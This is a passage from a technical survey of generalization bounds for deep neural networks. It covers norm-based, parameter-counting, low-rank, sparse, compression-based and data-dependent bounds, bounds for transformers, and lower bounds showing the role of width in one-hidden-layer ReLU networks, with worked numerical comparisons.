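If each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, the squared length of the input can be as large as h. When the depth and all spectral norms are constant, Daniely and Granot's error term is of order √(hF²/n), up to logarithmic factors. The 2017 bound gives √(h²F²/n) for the same class, because a (2,1) norm can be √h times the Frobenius norm. Daniely and Granot's bound therefore requires fewer examples by a factor of h. Their paper also proves a lower bound that matches their upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

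However, the saving depends on the scale of the inputs. If B = γ = 1, as in the ten-layer example, both arguments require on the order of hF² examples, so the power of h is the same. The saving reaches a full factor of h only when B/γ is at least about √h. There is also no saving if most of each matrix's weight is in a few neurons, since the (2,1) norm is then close to the Frobenius norm.

As in the 2017 theorem, F can measure the distance from a reference matrix. A standard random initialisation has a Frobenius norm of about √h, so measuring from zero gives hF² of about h², which is no better than counting the weights. If training moves each matrix of width 1,000 by a Frobenius distance of only 2, hF² is 4,000, whereas each layer has a million weights and the 2017 bound gives up to four million.

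### The cost in depth

Activation functions are harder to handle than matrices because applying a curved function to an unbiased estimate makes it biased. For example, a standard normal variable X is an unbiased estimate of 0, but X² has mean 1, not 0. Daniely and Granot avoid this problem with a Taylor series. The product of j independent unbiased estimates of a number is an unbiased estimate of its jth power, so they can estimate each term of the series separately.

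The series converges quickly only near the point of expansion, so the description begins with a fixed "seed" that approximates every hidden value to within a small constant. The proof always includes the first ½ log₃ h or so terms of the series and adds each later term with a probability that falls rapidly from one term to the next. As a result, each layer needs on the order of log h independent copies of the description of all the layers before it.

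These copies multiply from layer to layer. The description length in the final theorem contains the factor (log h)^(L+1) and a constant that depends on the depth, the spectral norms and the activation function. At width 1,000 the base-2 logarithm is about 10, so for ten layers this factor is about 10^11. The corresponding depth factor in the 2017 sample size is L³, which is 1,000 for ten layers. Even without activation functions, the published argument uses three copies per layer when the spectral norm is 1, which would give 3^L. The result is therefore useful only for shallow networks.

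The theorem also doesn't cover the ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so no Taylor series there. It does apply to the sigmoid and to ln(1 + e^x), a smooth version of the ReLU. The logarithm of n remains because the entropy still grows as 1/ε², the rate at which Dudley's integral produces a logarithm. *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension* (2022) relaxes the definition so that the description may depend on the distribution over the data points, and notes that the network bound still holds.

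### Counting weights instead

A quite different way to reduce the influence of the norms is to return to counting parameters. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, treat the whole network as a function of its W weights. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance t changes every loss by at most Λt. A ball of radius 1 in W dimensions can be covered by (3/r)^W balls of radius r, whichever norm measures the distance. Choosing r = ε/Λ gives a cover of the losses at scale ε with entropy

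W × ln(3Λ/ε).

The constant Λ contains the product of the spectral norms, but the bound depends on Λ only through its logarithm. This turns an exponential dependence on depth into a linear one.

In the theorem, β is the sum over all layers of the spectral norm of A_i − M_i, and each reference matrix M_i has a spectral norm of at most 1 + ν. The logarithm of the norm product is then at most β + νL. Apart from a minor condition on Λ, the gap between test and training loss is at most a constant times

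√( [W × (β + νL + ln(Bβ/γ)) + ln(1/δ)] / n ).

This bound contains neither of the two logarithms in the 2017 theorem. The proof does not choose among atoms, so no logarithm of the width arises. The logarithm of n disappears because the entropy grows only as ln(1/ε), so the fine scales in Dudley's integral contribute very little. The integral of √(W ln(3Λ/ε)) from 0 to 1 is at most √W × (√ln(3Λ) + 0.89), which does not involve n. Long and Sedghi use a lemma of Giné and Guillou for this step. They also prove a version that decreases as 1/n when the training loss is close to zero, but it includes a logarithm of n.

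To compare the bounds, Long and Sedghi consider layers equal to the identity plus a rescaled Hadamard matrix (a matrix of ±1 entries with orthogonal rows). Each layer has spectral norm 2 and is at spectral distance 1 and (2,1) distance h from the identity, where h is the width. For ten layers of width 1,024 with B = γ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound requires about 10^8 examples. The 2017 bound requires about 2.7 × 10^14, mostly because the product of the norms is 1,024.

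### Two ways to count the same cover

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* obtains a similar result from the 2017 sampling argument. For a layer with W weights, that argument averages k atoms drawn from a set of 2W. Counting the possible sequences of draws gives an entropy of at most k ln(2W). One can instead count how often each atom appears. Each appears between 0 and k times, so there are at most (k + 1)^(2W) averages, and the entropy is at most 2W ln(k + 1).

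Whether counting by draws or by atoms gives the smaller entropy depends on the scale. In the first layer of the ten-layer example, a typical error of 0.1 requires k = 400,000 draws, and the entropy is 5.8 million counting by draws and 26 million counting by atoms. At a typical error of 0.01, k is 40 million, and the entropy is 580 million by draws and 35 million by atoms. Since Dudley's integral covers all scales, the slower growth of the count by atoms at fine scales removes the logarithm of n.

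For the whole network, the norms again appear only inside a logarithm. They include the (2,1) norms, which can reintroduce a logarithm of the width. With the published constants, and with norms fixed in advance, the error term for the ten-layer example falls below 1 at about 2 × 10^11 examples, compared with 1.5 × 10^15 for the 2017 bound as published and 1.2 × 10^11 for the best PAC-Bayes figure. If every spectral norm were 2 and the margins stayed at 1, the count-based bound would require only about 75% more examples, whereas the 2017 bound would require about a million times as many.

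The count-based bound's insensitivity to the norms is also a disadvantage, because the bound barely changes when training constrains them. For an 18-layer residual network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the paper reports a norm-based bound on the Rademacher complexity of 10^10 and a count-based bound of 880. Constraining the norms during training reduced the first to 1.8 × 10^8 and the second only to 780, although the test error improved slightly, from 24% to 21%. Both bounds are too large to be useful guarantees.

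### Where the depth factor falls

Counting weights also removes almost all of the factor of L that comes from sharing the error among the layers. To see why, suppose that the entropy of a layer grows as (c/ε)^q for some exponent q. If L identical layers each receive an error of ε/L, the total entropy is

L × (cL/ε)^q = L^(q+1) × (c/ε)^q.

The error bound depends on the square root of the entropy, so the depth factor is L^((q+1)/2). The 2017 proof has q = 2, which gives L^(3/2). Parameter counting gives an entropy that is logarithmic in 1/ε, which corresponds to q = 0. Making each layer L times as accurate then only adds ln L to the logarithm, and the depth factor is √L.

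The depth factor is √L if the product of the spectral norms stays bounded, for example if every norm is at most 1. If every norm exceeds 1 by a fixed factor, the logarithm of the product grows in proportion to L, which contributes another √L and makes the depth factor L. Whether a paper reports √L or L can therefore depend on whether its soft-O notation hides this logarithm. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) keep it explicit in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, and argue that the resulting parameter-counting requirement, of order W × L examples for a network with W weights, agrees with classical lower bounds on the VC dimension.

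### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

The drawback of counting parameters is that the bound depends on W, which is of order Lh² for a fully connected network. Ledent and colleagues reduce this dependence for weight matrices of low or approximately low rank. An h × h matrix of rank r is the product of an h × r and an r × h matrix, so it takes about 2hr numbers to describe instead of h².

Trained matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but many of their singular values may be small. Ledent and colleagues therefore split each matrix into one part with the singular values above a chosen threshold τ and another with the rest. They count parameters for the first part and use a norm-based cover for the second.

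Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01, inputs have length 1, and every output must be correct to within 0.001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, counting all the weights gives an entropy of one million, and covering the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm gives 10.1/0.001², or about ten million. Splitting the matrix by singular value gives 119,000. The part with singular values of 1 has rank 10 and contributes 20,000, and the remainder has a squared Frobenius norm of 0.099 and contributes 99,000.

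The general proof uses the Schatten p-norm with p between 0 and 2. (For p below 1 this is only a "quasi-norm", because the triangle inequality fails.) If the sum of the pth powers of the singular values is at most S, at most S/τ^p of them can exceed τ. The squared Frobenius norm of the remainder is at most hτ². For inputs of length 1, the two parts have entropies of order

hS/τ^p and hτ²/ε².

Raising τ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. They are equal at τ^(p+2) = Sε², which gives an entropy of order h × S^(2/(p+2)) × ε^(−q), with q = 2p/(p + 2). The exponent q rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 2, so the entropy grows more slowly than ε^(−2), the borderline rate at which Dudley's integral adds a logarithm of n. The integral therefore no longer adds that logarithm, but the entropy itself still contains one because this kind of cover controls the largest error over all examples.

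Extending the argument to L layers gives a bound that holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training. The product of the spectral norms appears with the exponent p/(p + 2), which is at most ½. When p approaches 0, the sum of the pth powers approaches the rank, the norm product disappears into the logarithms, and the main term becomes

√( (L/n) × [sum over the layers of (input width + output width) × rank] ).

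For layers of width h and rank r, the number of examples required is of order L²hr. The exponent on the width increases with p, and even at p = 2 the result does not reduce to the 2017 bound. Ledent and colleagues also find that zero is usually the best reference matrix for their bound, because the difference between a trained matrix and its random initialisation need not have low rank.

Some theory suggests that training produces low-rank matrices. In a deep linear network, which has no activation functions, the L layers multiply to a single matrix. Ledent and colleagues quote a theorem that the smallest possible sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms is L times the sum of that matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, therefore acts increasingly like a penalty on the matrix's rank as depth increases. With activation functions,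 similar results hold only under particular conditions.

### Splitting a matrix by its entries

Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to sparse matrices, in which most weights are zero or nearly zero. They split each matrix by the size of its entries instead of its singular values. The large entries are few, so they count them, and they cover the many small entries by norm. In the limit p = 0, the main term is

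√( (L/n) × [number of non-zero weights in the network] ).

This limit also follows directly from a union bound over all levels of sparsity. The soft-O again hides a logarithm of the width, since describing the network requires listing the positions of the non-zero weights. For example, choosing 4,000 positions out of a million adds about 6.5 per non-zero weight to the entropy.

Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. The identity matrix of width 1,000 has only 1,000 non-zero entries but full rank, so the sparse bound is far better for it. The low-rank bound is better for a rank-one matrix with no zero entries.

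For positive p, Nong and Ledent's bound multiplies the norms by an additional factor of about h^(3/2), raised to the power p/(p + 2). They describe this factor as an artefact of the proof. Part of it comes from switching between norms from one layer to the next, and part from the crude estimate of the small entries.

The next table applies these bounds to the ten-layer example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each matrix has exactly four non-zero singular values, all equal to 1. In the first two columns of numbers, all weights are non-zero and all rows have the same length. In the last column, each matrix has four non-zero rows with a thousand weights each.

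| Bound | Equal rows | Equal rows, weights doubled, margins still 1 | Four non-zero rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 bound | 4 million | 4 × 10^12 | 16,000 |
| Count of all weights | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Rank | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Count of non-zero weights | 100 million | 100 million | 400,000 |

The last three rows include the factor of L for the logarithm of the norm product. When all spectral norms are 1, this factor is unnecessary, and removing it divides the values in those rows by ten. The 2017 bound is still the smallest when the norms are 1 and all the nonzero weights belong to a few neurons, but it is by far the largest when the norms are 2.

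Nong and Ledent tested their bound on networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that encourages sparsity. They left out all logarithms except that of the norm product, which they replaced with √L. Both the sparse and the low-rank bounds were much smaller than a plain parameter count, but they describe their bounds as still vacuous for large, deep networks. Both papers also prove versions in which measured activations replace part of the norm product.

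### The 2026 bounds for transformers

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* extends the split by singular values to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers have a depth factor of L^(3/2) and a further factor of C^L, where C limits how much one block can magnify an error. If all layers use the same p, the new bound has the depth factor

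L^((2p+2)/(p+2)),

and the factor C^L acquires the exponent p/(p + 2). The depth factor is L for p = 0 and L^(3/2) for p = 2. So the theorem lowers the power of L by at most ½, and leaves it unchanged if the Frobenius norm describes the matrices. The exponential factor falls in both cases: C^L disappears at p = 0 and becomes C^(L/2) at p = 2. If C is above 1, this second improvement is much the larger one for deep networks. For p = 0, the main term is of order L√(hr/n) for matrices of width h and rank r.

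The power of L is lower because each layer's entropy grows more slowly. With q = 2p/(p + 2), dividing the error among the layers and adding their entropies contribute a factor of L^((q+1)/2), and the logarithm of the norm product contributes another √L, which together give exactly the published exponent. For layers with norms above 1, counting therefore replaces the factor of L from dividing the error with a factor of √L. Reducing the total dependence to √L would also require a norm product that does not grow with depth.

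The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has a spectral norm below a fixed constant and that the activation function is Lipschitz and maps zero to zero. Each block uses a single attention head and normalises its output so that the vector for each token has length at most 1. The theorem also excludes non-zero matrices with exponentially small norms.

All of this applies beyond attention, and the improved depth factor carries over to plain ReLU networks. The bounds of Ledent and colleagues and of Nong and Ledent have the same depth exponent. A plain network lacks the normalisation, so the inputs to a layer can grow with the product of the earlier spectral norms. This product affects only the logarithm at p = 0, but at larger p it multiplies the bound, though with a smaller exponent than in the 2017 theorem.

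### A claim of depth independence

*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) claims a larger improvement. It states that the Rademacher complexity of networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations does not depend on depth, which would improve on the √L of Golowich and colleagues. The approach is a form of peeling that limits the sum of each neuron's absolute weights instead of the spectral norm.

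The crucial step is a lemma for passing through an activation function without the usual factor of 2. For the ReLU, it bounds the complexity after the activation by the complexity of a larger class, which contains every pre-activation function f and its absolute value |f|. This bound is correct and follows from the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. But the absolute value is also non-linear, so the proof must still bound the complexity of the functions |f| before it can continue to the layer below.

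That can cancel everything the step saved. Consider two data points and the functions with outputs (c, −c), where c lies between −1 and 1. For random signs, the largest absolute value of the signed sum is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 1. Adding the absolute values of these functions adds the output vector (1, 1). Either (1, −1) or (1, 1) now always has a signed sum of ±2, so the average rises to 2. Applying the ReLU to the original functions would have left the average at 1. Repeating the lemma layer by layer could therefore bring back the factor of 2 per layer that Golowich and colleagues moved into a logarithm.

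For tanh, the enlarged class contains only the functions and their negatives. A layer whose weights can change sign already includes both, so the step does not loosen the bound. This agrees with what Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015 for activations with this symmetry. For the ReLU, Truong's contraction lemmas do not by themselves remove the √L. Sellke's argument removes it in many cases, but for bounds that use the product of Frobenius norms.

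## Can the product of spectral norms be replaced by quantities measured on the data?

If each layer of a ten-layer network has a spectral norm of 1.5, the product of the norms is about 58. An input is stretched this much only if it enters each layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. Two layers can instead undo each other's stretching. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) both have spectral norm 2, but applying one after the other leaves every vector unchanged.

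Trained networks are much less sensitive to noise than the product of spectral norms suggests. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise had 10% of the length of the layer's normal input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

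Stretching measured on the training data cannot simply replace the product in the bound, because the weights depend on that data and the measured value may be misleadingly small. For example, 100 training inputs with 1,000 coordinates span at most 100 directions. The first weight matrix could stretch the other 900 directions by any amount without changing any hidden vector on the training data, while a new input might lie mostly in those directions. The standard Rademacher inequality does not apply directly, because it needs a class of networks fixed before anyone sees the data, and the class of networks that stretch these n examples very little depends on the data. A proof must therefore also show that the measured property holds on most new inputs.

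### Compressing the network

Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the error of a simpler network. Suppose q numbers, each with at most r possible values, describe a network whose outputs are within γ of the original network's on all n training examples. With high probability, the simpler network's test error is at most the fraction of training examples that the original classifies with margin at most γ, plus a term of order √(q ln(r)/n). This term depends on q and r because the proof counts only the simpler networks.

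They first use this to give a short proof of the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. They remove from each weight matrix all singular values smaller than θ times the largest. At most (stable rank)/θ² singular values remain, which limits how many numbers are needed to describe the matrix. Like the earlier proofs, this one assumes that later layers magnify errors as much as their spectral norms allow, so θ must be about γ/(3LB) divided by the product of the norms.

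Their main theorem instead uses a random compression that stores only the inner products of each weight matrix with random ±1 matrices chosen in advance. The resulting error resembles Gaussian noise, which spreads over all directions, so later layers magnify it less than the signal. Two measured quantities capture this difference.

- The layer cushion μ_i is the largest number such that ‖A_i z‖ ≥ μ_i ‖A_i‖_F ‖z‖ for every vector z that the training examples feed into layer i.
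- The interlayer cushion ν_i is the corresponding number for the Jacobians from layer i to later layers, with an upper limit of 1/√h for a layer of width h. A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of one layer's values with respect to another's.

Let f(x) be the network's output and c the largest factor by which a ReLU layer shortens a training example's hidden vector. If the network also responds almost linearly to the compression noise, the error term is, up to logarithms,

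(cL/γ) × max ‖f(x)‖ × √( [1/(μ_1²ν_1²) + … + 1/(μ_L²ν_L²)] / n ).

This bound uses the measured output length in place of B times the product of spectral norms. The rest of the bound closely resembles the PAC-Bayes bound, since 1/μ_i² is at least the stable rank of A_i and 1/ν_i² is at least the width. The depth factor is still at least L^(3/2) for similar layers, and the logarithms of n and h remain under the square root. In the ten-layer example, where the product of spectral norms is 1, the bound is again 2,000/√n if the outputs have length 1 and the cushions are as large as possible.

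Arora and colleagues found that their bound for VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 was orders of magnitude below earlier ones. Without depth factors and logarithms, the 2017 expression was about 10^15. Under the new bound, one layer with 2.4 million weights has about 23,000 effective parameters, but an earlier layer with 590,000 weights has 3.5 million. The seven layers they list have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, so with 50,000 training images the bound is still far above 1.

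The theorem also covers only the compressed network. The two networks agree on the training examples, but the proof does not guarantee that they agree on new inputs. The singular-value argument does not have this gap, because its worst-case error estimate applies to every input. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later developed a compression framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

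### Carrying measured conditions over to new data

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves a bound for the original network by showing that the measured conditions also hold on most new inputs. The proof takes the conditions one at a time, starting with those on the layers nearest the input.

Suppose the conditions on the earlier layers hold on most new inputs. On those inputs, a little noise in the weights hardly changes the quantity in the next condition. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how much the noisy network's behaviour can differ between training and new data, so the next condition must also hold on most new inputs. Each step adds an error term, and the number of steps is proportional to the depth.

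For ReLU networks, the conditions require short hidden vectors, small Jacobians and pre-activations that are not too close to zero. (A pre-activation is the number that enters a ReLU.) The last condition ensures that the noise does not switch any ReLU on or off. If D is the Frobenius distance of all the weights from their random initial values, the error term is of order

L × D/(σ√n),

up to logarithms, where σ is the largest noise level that the conditions allow.

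This bound has no product of spectral norms, but its other factors are no smaller than before. The term 1/σ still contains a factor of √h, and the logarithms remain. Even if the Jacobians and hidden vectors do not grow with depth, the sum over layers in 1/σ grows as L, and D grows as √L when each layer moves equally far. Multiplying these by the L in front gives a depth factor of L^(5/2).

The new quantity is the reciprocal of the smallest absolute pre-activation on the training data. A network with 27 hidden layers of 40 neurons has 10.8 million pre-activations on 10,000 examples, and some will be extremely close to zero. If their distribution has positive density at zero, the smallest typically shrinks as 1/n. Its reciprocal then grows as n, which outweighs the bound's 1/√n factor, so the bound gets worse with more data.

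Nagarajan and Kolter measured the terms on networks of width 40 trained on MNIST. Apart from the pre-activation term, they were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew with depth L as about 1.57^L. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms grew as 2.15^L, which amounts to about 6,700 times as much growth over 28 layers. For shallower networks, the complete bound was orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds, but at 28 layers it was smaller. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations would reduce it by orders of magnitude, but the result would no longer be a valid bound.

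### A loss that switches off

A different approach builds the measured conditions into the loss. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, choose a limit κ for each hidden quantity and define a soft indicator. It is 1 when the quantity is at most κ, falls linearly, and reaches 0 at 2κ. The augmented loss is

1 − (1 − ramp loss) × (product of all the soft indicators).

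If the ramp loss is 0.2 and one quantity is at 1.5κ while the others are within their limits, the augmented loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Once any quantity reaches 2κ, the augmented loss is 1 regardless of the network's output.

The augmented loss is never below the ramp loss, so it is enough to bound the expected augmented loss. If every training example is within the limits, the two losses are equal on the training data. Since the limits are constants, the class of augmented losses does not depend on the data, so the standard inequality applies. Inputs on which the network exceeds the limits count as errors, and the bound shows that such errors are rare. A grid of possible limits then covers the values that training produces.

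The difficult part is showing that the augmented loss changes slowly with each hidden layer. Because the indicators also depend on the hidden layers, bounding the derivatives of the output is not enough, so Wei and Ma also bound the Jacobians between all pairs of layers. Their proof requires these Jacobians to change gradually, which rules out the ReLU. They sketch a version for ReLU networks, but it reintroduces the reciprocal of the pre-activations.

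Let J be the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between layers on the training data, and t the greatest length of any input or hidden vector, with both at least 1. Write b_i for the (2,1) norm of A_i and e_i for the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a network that classifies every training example with margin at least γ, the simplified error term is, up to logarithms,

[ (J/γ + L³J²) × t × (1 + Σ b_i^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²J × (1 + Σ e_i^(2/3))^(3/2) ] / √n,

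plus a smaller term for the failure probability.

The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the error among the layers, as in the 2017 proof. The bound no longer contains the product of spectral norms, but its explicit depth factor has risen to L^(9/2) for similar layers. For a network with a smooth activation, the ten-layer example's matrices and J = t = 1, the first part alone is about 2,000,000/√n, compared with 2,000/√n for the 2017 bound. Wei and Ma's full theorem treats each Jacobian separately and is less crude, but both logarithms remain.

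### The all-layer margin

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) changes the definition of the margin instead of the loss. It replaces the ordinary margin, which measures how far the output is from a mistake, with the all-layer margin, which measures the smallest combined disturbance to all the layers that would cause a mistake.

Let f_i be the function that layer i computes, and let z_0 = x be the input. Adding a disturbance δ_i at every layer gives the hidden vectors

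z_i = f_i(z_(i−1)) + ‖z_(i−1)‖ × δ_i.

The all-layer margin m(x) is the smallest value of √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) for which the network misclassifies x. It is zero if the network already gets x wrong. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

This definition prevents errors from growing as they pass through the network. Suppose we replace each layer f_i with an approximation g_i whose output differs from that of f_i by at most ε_i times the length of the input. If we start with the smallest disturbance that makes the original network fail and add (f_i(z_(i−1)) − g_i(z_(i−1)))/‖z_(i−1)‖ to each δ_i, we cancel each approximation error at the layer where it arises. The new network then has the same hidden vectors as the disturbed original and makes the same mistake. The all-layer margin therefore changes by at most √(ε_1² + … + ε_L²), which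 does not depend on the spectral norms of later layers.

If the entropy of layer i is at most C_i²/ε_i², the best division of the error gives a total entropy of (C_1 + … + C_L)²/ε². For networks with no training errors, Wei and Ma obtain a test error of order

((C_1 + … + C_L)/√n) × √(average of 1/m(x)² over the training data) × ln² n,

plus a term of order (ln n + ln(1/δ))/n, where δ is the failure probability.

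For similar layers, the sum of the C_i contributes only a factor of L, because the squares of the errors add. But the all-layer margin usually shrinks as the network gets deeper, since there are more places to disturb it. To first order, m(x) is at least the ordinary margin divided by

√( (J_1 t_0)² + … + (J_L t_(L−1))² ),

where J_i is the spectral norm of the Jacobian from layer i to the output and t_(i−1) is the length of the vector entering layer i, both measured at x. If all these products are alike, the square root contributes another √L and the total is again L^(3/2). In the ten-layer example with every J_i and t_i equal to 1, m(x) is about 0.32 and each C_i is 63.2, apart from a logarithm of the width. The result is 2,000/√n once more.

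This version still improves on the augmented loss because it averages over examples, whereas the earlier bound combines separate maxima. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma make the first-order estimate rigorous by adding terms that contain ratios of Jacobians. For ReLU networks, they state a bound in terms of m(x) itself, which avoids the pre-activations. But m(x) is hard to compute. Any disturbance that causes a mistake gives an upper limit on m(x), whereas a guarantee needs a lower limit. The logarithm of n is also squared, unlike in the 2017 bound, and the logarithm of the width remains under a square root.

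### Measuring only the hidden vectors

Nong and Ledent use a simpler augmented loss to tighten their sparse-weight bound. This loss is the larger of the ramp loss and a penalty on the length of each hidden vector. The penalty is zero up to a threshold and rises to 1 at twice the threshold. Training examples may exceed a threshold, but the bound includes an added term equal to the fraction that do.

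In the term for layer i, this replaces B × s_1 × … × s_(i−1) with the greatest measured length of a vector entering layer i. The loss does not limit the Jacobians, so the proof works for ReLU networks without any condition on the pre-activations. But the proof still assumes that later layers magnify an error as much as possible, so the product s_(i+1) × … × s_L remains.

For ten layers with spectral norms of 1.5, the original bound multiplies every layer's term by nine of these norms, a factor of about 38. If B = 1 and the hidden vectors also have length at most 1, this factor falls to 1 for the last layer but is still about 38 for the first. The bound can therefore still grow exponentially with depth, although the sparse-weight theorem raises these factors to a power below 1. The logarithms and the rest of the dependence on depth are essentially unchanged.

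### Counting the directions that the features use

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) moves the stretching factors into a logarithm. It gives each trained network its own measure of complexity, based on how many directions the network's hidden vectors occupy.

Let F_(i−1) be the table of vectors that enter layer i of the trained network on the n training examples. The difference between the outputs of two networks is exactly a sum of L terms, each giving the effect of changing one weight matrix. Li and Xu arrange the sum so that the change to A_i, the weight matrix of layer i, acts on F_(i−1). A change to A_i therefore has little effect in directions where the vectors in F_(i−1) have only small components.

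Write λ_k for the squared singular values of F_(i−1), in decreasing order. Let M_i be the largest factor by which the layers after i can magnify a change, for networks close to the trained one, and let R be proportional to the Frobenius norm of all the weights together. At accuracy ε, define

x_k = 8 L M_i² R² λ_k / (nε²).

The effective dimension of the layer is half the sum of ln x_k over the directions k for which x_k is at least 4. Multiplying this by the sum of the layer's input and output widths, then adding over all layers, gives the "Riemannian dimension", apart from an extra ln n and a logarithm of the width for each layer. The output width appears because every neuron has its own weight along each direction. The input width appears because the directions must also be specified, since they are not known before the data are seen. The error term is of order 1/√n times the integral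 over ε of the square root of the Riemannian dimension.

Replacing each ln x_k with the larger x_k gives a spectral-norm bound. The sum of the λ_k is the squared Frobenius norm of F_(i−1), which is at most nB² times the product of the squared spectral norms of the earlier layers. The spectral norms of the later layers similarly bound M_i. When all layers have equal spectral norms, the result matches the PAC-Bayes expression of Neyshabur and colleagues, including its factor of L^(3/2), up to constants and logarithms. The entropy is again of order 1/ε², so Dudley's integral brings back the logarithm of n.

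This replacement loosens the bound only slightly when x_k is small, but greatly when it is large. In a fifty-layer network whose layers have spectral norm 2, x_k can contain a factor of 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29, whose natural logarithm is only about 68. Li and Xu give an explicit example where their bound is exponentially smaller than a spectral-norm bound. Such a gap can arise when features have low rank. If the vectors entering each layer lie in a q-dimensional subspace, the effective dimension is at most q/2 times a logarithm of the norms, so the bound grows polynomially with depth even when the product of norms grows exponentially.

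In this low-rank case, no logarithm of n multiplies the main term, and the depth factor is √L, or L if ln M_i grows in proportion to the depth. However, the bound depends explicitly on the width. For ten layers of width 1,000 with four directions each, the widths times the directions add up to 80,000. Ledent and colleagues' bound gives the same count for weight matrices of rank four, but this low-rank case requires only the features to have low rank.

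The advantage depends on how quickly the λ_k fall. A larger M_i makes more directions count. If the λ_k fall exponentially, the number of directions that count grows only as the logarithm of M_i. If they fall slowly, almost every direction may count, and the bound then becomes similar to a count of all the weights.

Li and Xu's unconditional theorem also depends on unseen data. It uses the features of the whole data distribution as well as those of the training examples, so it cannot be computed from the training data. A second theorem uses only the training features, but assumes that new data have little weight in directions where the training features have little. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this assumption. In their experiments, which use only the training features, most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, have an effective rank close to zero. Those values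 would give a guarantee only if the assumption held, and the theorems cover fully connected networks, not residual ones.

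## What do the lower bounds prove for networks with one hidden layer?

The bounds discussed so far are upper limits on the number of examples a network needs. Only a lower bound can show that a factor in such a limit is unavoidable. Lower bounds are most complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These networks compute u·σ(Ax), where A is the h × d weight matrix of the hidden layer, d is the number of input coordinates, σ is the activation function and u is the vector of output weights. Let s_1 be the limit on the spectral norm of A, and s_2 the limit on the length of u.

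For these networks, the effect of width is nearly settled. If only the spectral norms of the weights are bounded, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the width h, provided the inputs have enough coordinates. Bounding the Frobenius norm of A as well removes this dependence on h.

### Why Rademacher lower bounds can mislead

A lower bound on Rademacher complexity may only show that a network's outputs can be large, which a bounded loss ignores. Fat-shattering dimension is the better test, because larger outputs alone need not increase it. For example, linear predictors can never shatter more points than the inputs have coordinates, however long their weight vectors are. (To shatter a set of points is to realise every pattern of high and low outputs on it.)

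The limit follows from linear algebra. Any d + 1 inputs with d coordinates satisfy a linear relation c_1x_1 + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, in which not all the c_i are zero. Suppose a linear predictor's output is above the threshold t wherever c_i is positive and below t wherever c_i is negative. Subtracting t from each output, multiplying by c_i and adding up gives a positive number. Because the predictor is linear, this number equals −t times the sum of the c_i, which is the same for every linear predictor. The opposite pattern requires it to be negative, so no class of linear predictors can realise both patterns.

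Earlier lower bounds did not isolate the effect of width. Vardi and colleagues point out that the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Golowich and colleagues concern Rademacher complexity, and that the one that depends on width also needs several outputs. Daniely and Granot's 2019 paper contains a fat-shattering bound of about d² points, but it uses inputs of length √d and networks of width up to d, so it does not show whether the bound is due to the network's width or the inputs' length.

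### The width lower bound

Vardi and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of width h can shatter at least a constant times

h × (s_1 s_2 B/ε)²

points at scale ε. The theorem requires this number to exceed a constant times 1 + s_1² + h, and the number of input coordinates must be at least some polynomial in the other quantities. Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear predictor with weights of length at most s_1s_2, and the factor of h would disappear.

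A matrix of random signs shows where this factor comes from. Let M be an h × h matrix with entries chosen at random from 1/√h and −1/√h. Its spectral norm stays near 2 as h grows, because positive and negative entries largely cancel. Replacing each entry with its absolute value removes the cancellation and raises the norm to √h. The ReLU has half this effect, since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

The proof turns this into a network that can produce any set of labels.

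1. Take m inputs of length B at right angles to one another, and an h × m matrix V of random signs.
2. Given labels of 0 or 1, choose A so that it maps each input with label 1 to δ times the corresponding column of V, and each input with label 0 to zero.
3. Make every output weight s_2/√h. An input with label 0 then gives an output of 0. For an input with label 1, about half the neurons receive δ and the rest −δ. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the output is about s_2√h δ/2.
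4. The spectral norm of V is about √h + √m, so A stays within its limit if δ is s_1B/(√h + √m).

The construction works as long as the output for label 1 is at least 2ε. With s_1 = s_2 = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it shatters about 2,250 points at width 1,000 and 22,500 at width 10,000. Linear predictors with the same norm limits can shatter only about 100 points.

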